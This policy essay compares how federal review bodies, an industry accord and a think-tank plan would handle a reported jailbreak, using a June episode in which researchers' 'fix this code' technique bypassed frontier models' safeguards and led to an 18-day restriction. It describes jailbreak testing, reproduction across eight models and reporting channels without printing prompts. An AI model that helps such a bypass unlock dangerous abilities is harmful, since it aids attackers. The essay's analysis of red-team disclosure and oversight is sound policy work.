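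*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. He knows the model from finance, where the SEC oversees the brokers' self-regulatory body and hears appeals from firms that the body disciplines. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if the government and other interested groups take part. Such a body could bring together red-teamers from every major developer, which no agency can afford to do. But its members would be grading jailbreaks of each other's models, which might make them all lenient.

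### The June report under each arrangement

The table covers the federal arrangements and the one detailed proposal for jailbreaks.

| Arrangement | Who receives a report | Who tests it | Who decides | Time limit | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, for software flaws | Agencies and companies | Agencies set repair priorities | None published | Patches |
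| Model review under the June 2 order | Federal agencies, from the developer | Agencies, with classified tests | The NSA's director, on whether a model is covered | Up to 30 days' access | Not the threshold |
| White House accord | The developer's internal team and board | That team and an outside auditor | The developer | None for a single jailbreak | No stated duty to publish |
| Super Intelligence Force | A channel that Michael is to build | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
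| CNAS plan | CAISI and the NSA | Both, on several models | Government officials, guided by severity | None proposed | An account the process approves |

None of these lets the developer appeal a federal restriction. Under export law, the developer can apply for a licence or sue, but neither is likely to get a model back online within days.

If all of these measures had been in place when Amazon's researchers made their discovery, the clearinghouse would have changed nothing, because the flaws in their experiment were either already catalogued or deliberately planted.

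The NSA's review might have helped a lot. Its testers would already have compared Mythos 5 with other models, so they would have known which tasks only Mythos-class models could do. They could have tried "fix this code" on those tasks to see whether the technique unlocked the dangerous abilities officials feared. But if nobody had run that test, an official label confirming that the model was exceptional would probably have strengthened the case for restricting it.

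Under the accord, Anthropic would have had an auditor who could check its claim that the finding was minor, but nothing would have put that auditor on the Friday calls. Officials could have received a written report with prompts and outputs through the task force's channel, perhaps before Amazon's chief executive mentioned the matter on a call about something else. They would still have needed someone to run the prompts on GPT-5.5.

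The CNAS procedure would have changed the evidence most. Giving Amazon's tasks to other public models takes only hours, and all eight models named in Anthropic's later comparison reproduced the exploit. Officials could plausibly have had a similar result before they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models. Testing variants on harder tasks would have taken days, so on Friday officials could have concluded only that the technique added nothing on the tasks tried and that its effect on harder ones was unknown. They could still have restricted Fable 5 on that basis and told Anthropic which result would end the restriction.

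H.R. 9363 would have paid for more testers without giving them a part in the decision. CAISI's testing seems to have had little effect on the outcome in June, so if its budget had been doubled, officials might still have overlooked its report, even if the report was better. A licensed auditor under the Great American AI Act would have known Anthropic's systems well but had no more influence over Lutnick than CAISI did.

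The recommendation on trusted partners might have mattered more than any of the testing reforms. Published criteria would have let officials and Anthropic settle their dispute over access to Mythos separately. If that dispute was one of the real reasons for the June order, even a perfect assessment of Amazon's jailbreak might not have prevented the restriction.

### Whether findings should bind officials

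Congress could bar the government from restricting a model because of a jailbreak unless testers had found a capability gain. The company would then know what it had to disprove, and officials couldn't declare an emergency because they had misunderstood a routine bypass. But testers can only report on the tasks they tried. They may not know that a foreign intelligence service is waiting for this technique, and voters cannot remove them if they are wrong. Binding findings would also give developers and politicians a strong reason to influence who does the testing. The White House removed one CAISI director after four days even though the centre's findings weren't binding.

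A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. If testers choose hard tasks, try variants and still find that the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, officials should not be able to cite the jailbreak as grounds for a restriction. If testers find that it does give an attacker something new, officials could impose a restriction but would not have to, because they would still need to consider who the adversary is, what the targets are and what defenders would lose. Officials could still act on other grounds, such as evidence that a hostile group had stolen the model, but they would have to state those grounds to the developer or, if the grounds were secret, to a reviewer with security clearance.

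CNAS prefers to inform officials and let them decide. This is close to what happened in June, when the NSA reportedly confirmed the bypass and officials took that as proof of the danger. Advice would work better if testers had to answer fixed questions about reliability, capability gain and what they had not tested, and if an official who rejected their answer had to write down why. This takes an hour and leaves the decision with officials, though a determined official can still write a poor reason and go ahead.

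Publication lets other people notice a poor reason. In June, about a hundred security professionals argued about a report that almost none of them had read. If the government had published the tasks and the comparison, they could have rerun the comparison over the weekend. That would have been too late to prevent the shutdown, but it might have shortened it. Publication works only if officials can't stop it, as they did with CAISI's model assessments that same month.

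Congress could require that reports go to its own committees, which can read classified material. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win support from large majorities in both parties, though he hosts a podcast that favours stricter AI rules and may be optimistic. By his count, Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November. A bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump.

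### Acting before the tests are finished

Officials may have good reason not to wait for any of this. Once somebody posts a dangerous technique online, criminals can copy it within hours. Whether to restrict the model during testing depends on three estimates. Let *q* be the chance that the jailbreak gives attackers something new and serious, *h* the damage to expect each day if it does and the model stays available, and *c* the daily loss to honest users from a withdrawal. If a withdrawal would remove the danger, it is justified during testing when

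*q* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose officials put *q* at 5% and *h* at ten times *c*. The expected damage is then half the cost of withdrawal, so the model should stay up. If the technique becomes public and *h* rises to fifty times *c*, the expected damage is two and a half times the cost, and they should withdraw the model. The case for a 90-minute deadline in June was weaker because Amazon had reported its technique privately and nobody has shown that attackers had it.

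The formula omits the length of the tests because a longer test increases both sides equally, but the length does affect how much harm a mistake does. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days. If testers had needed three days and officials had then lifted the restriction, honest users would have lost a sixth as much. Faster testing is therefore valuable even to officials who intend to restrict a model before testing it.

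Secrecy has practical benefits too. A developer may share more if competitors can't read the results, and adversaries would learn from a published threshold which abilities worry the NSA. But a central store of unreleased models' weaknesses would attract spies. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern about the sensitive model details and threat data gathered under the June 2 order, and a collection of working jailbreaks would be an even more tempting target. The government could limit the damage from a theft by deleting the prompts once the developer has repaired the safeguard and keeping only the success rates and comparisons.

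An emergency power with an expiry date would address much of the case for speed and secrecy. Officials could restrict a model immediately, on classified grounds if necessary, but the restriction would lapse after perhaps five days unless they renewed it with a written test result. A cleared laboratory outside the NSA could check that result, and the developer could submit its own comparison before the renewal. Five days would have been ample time to run Amazon's tasks on eight other models, though it would not be enough to test every variant of a difficult technique.
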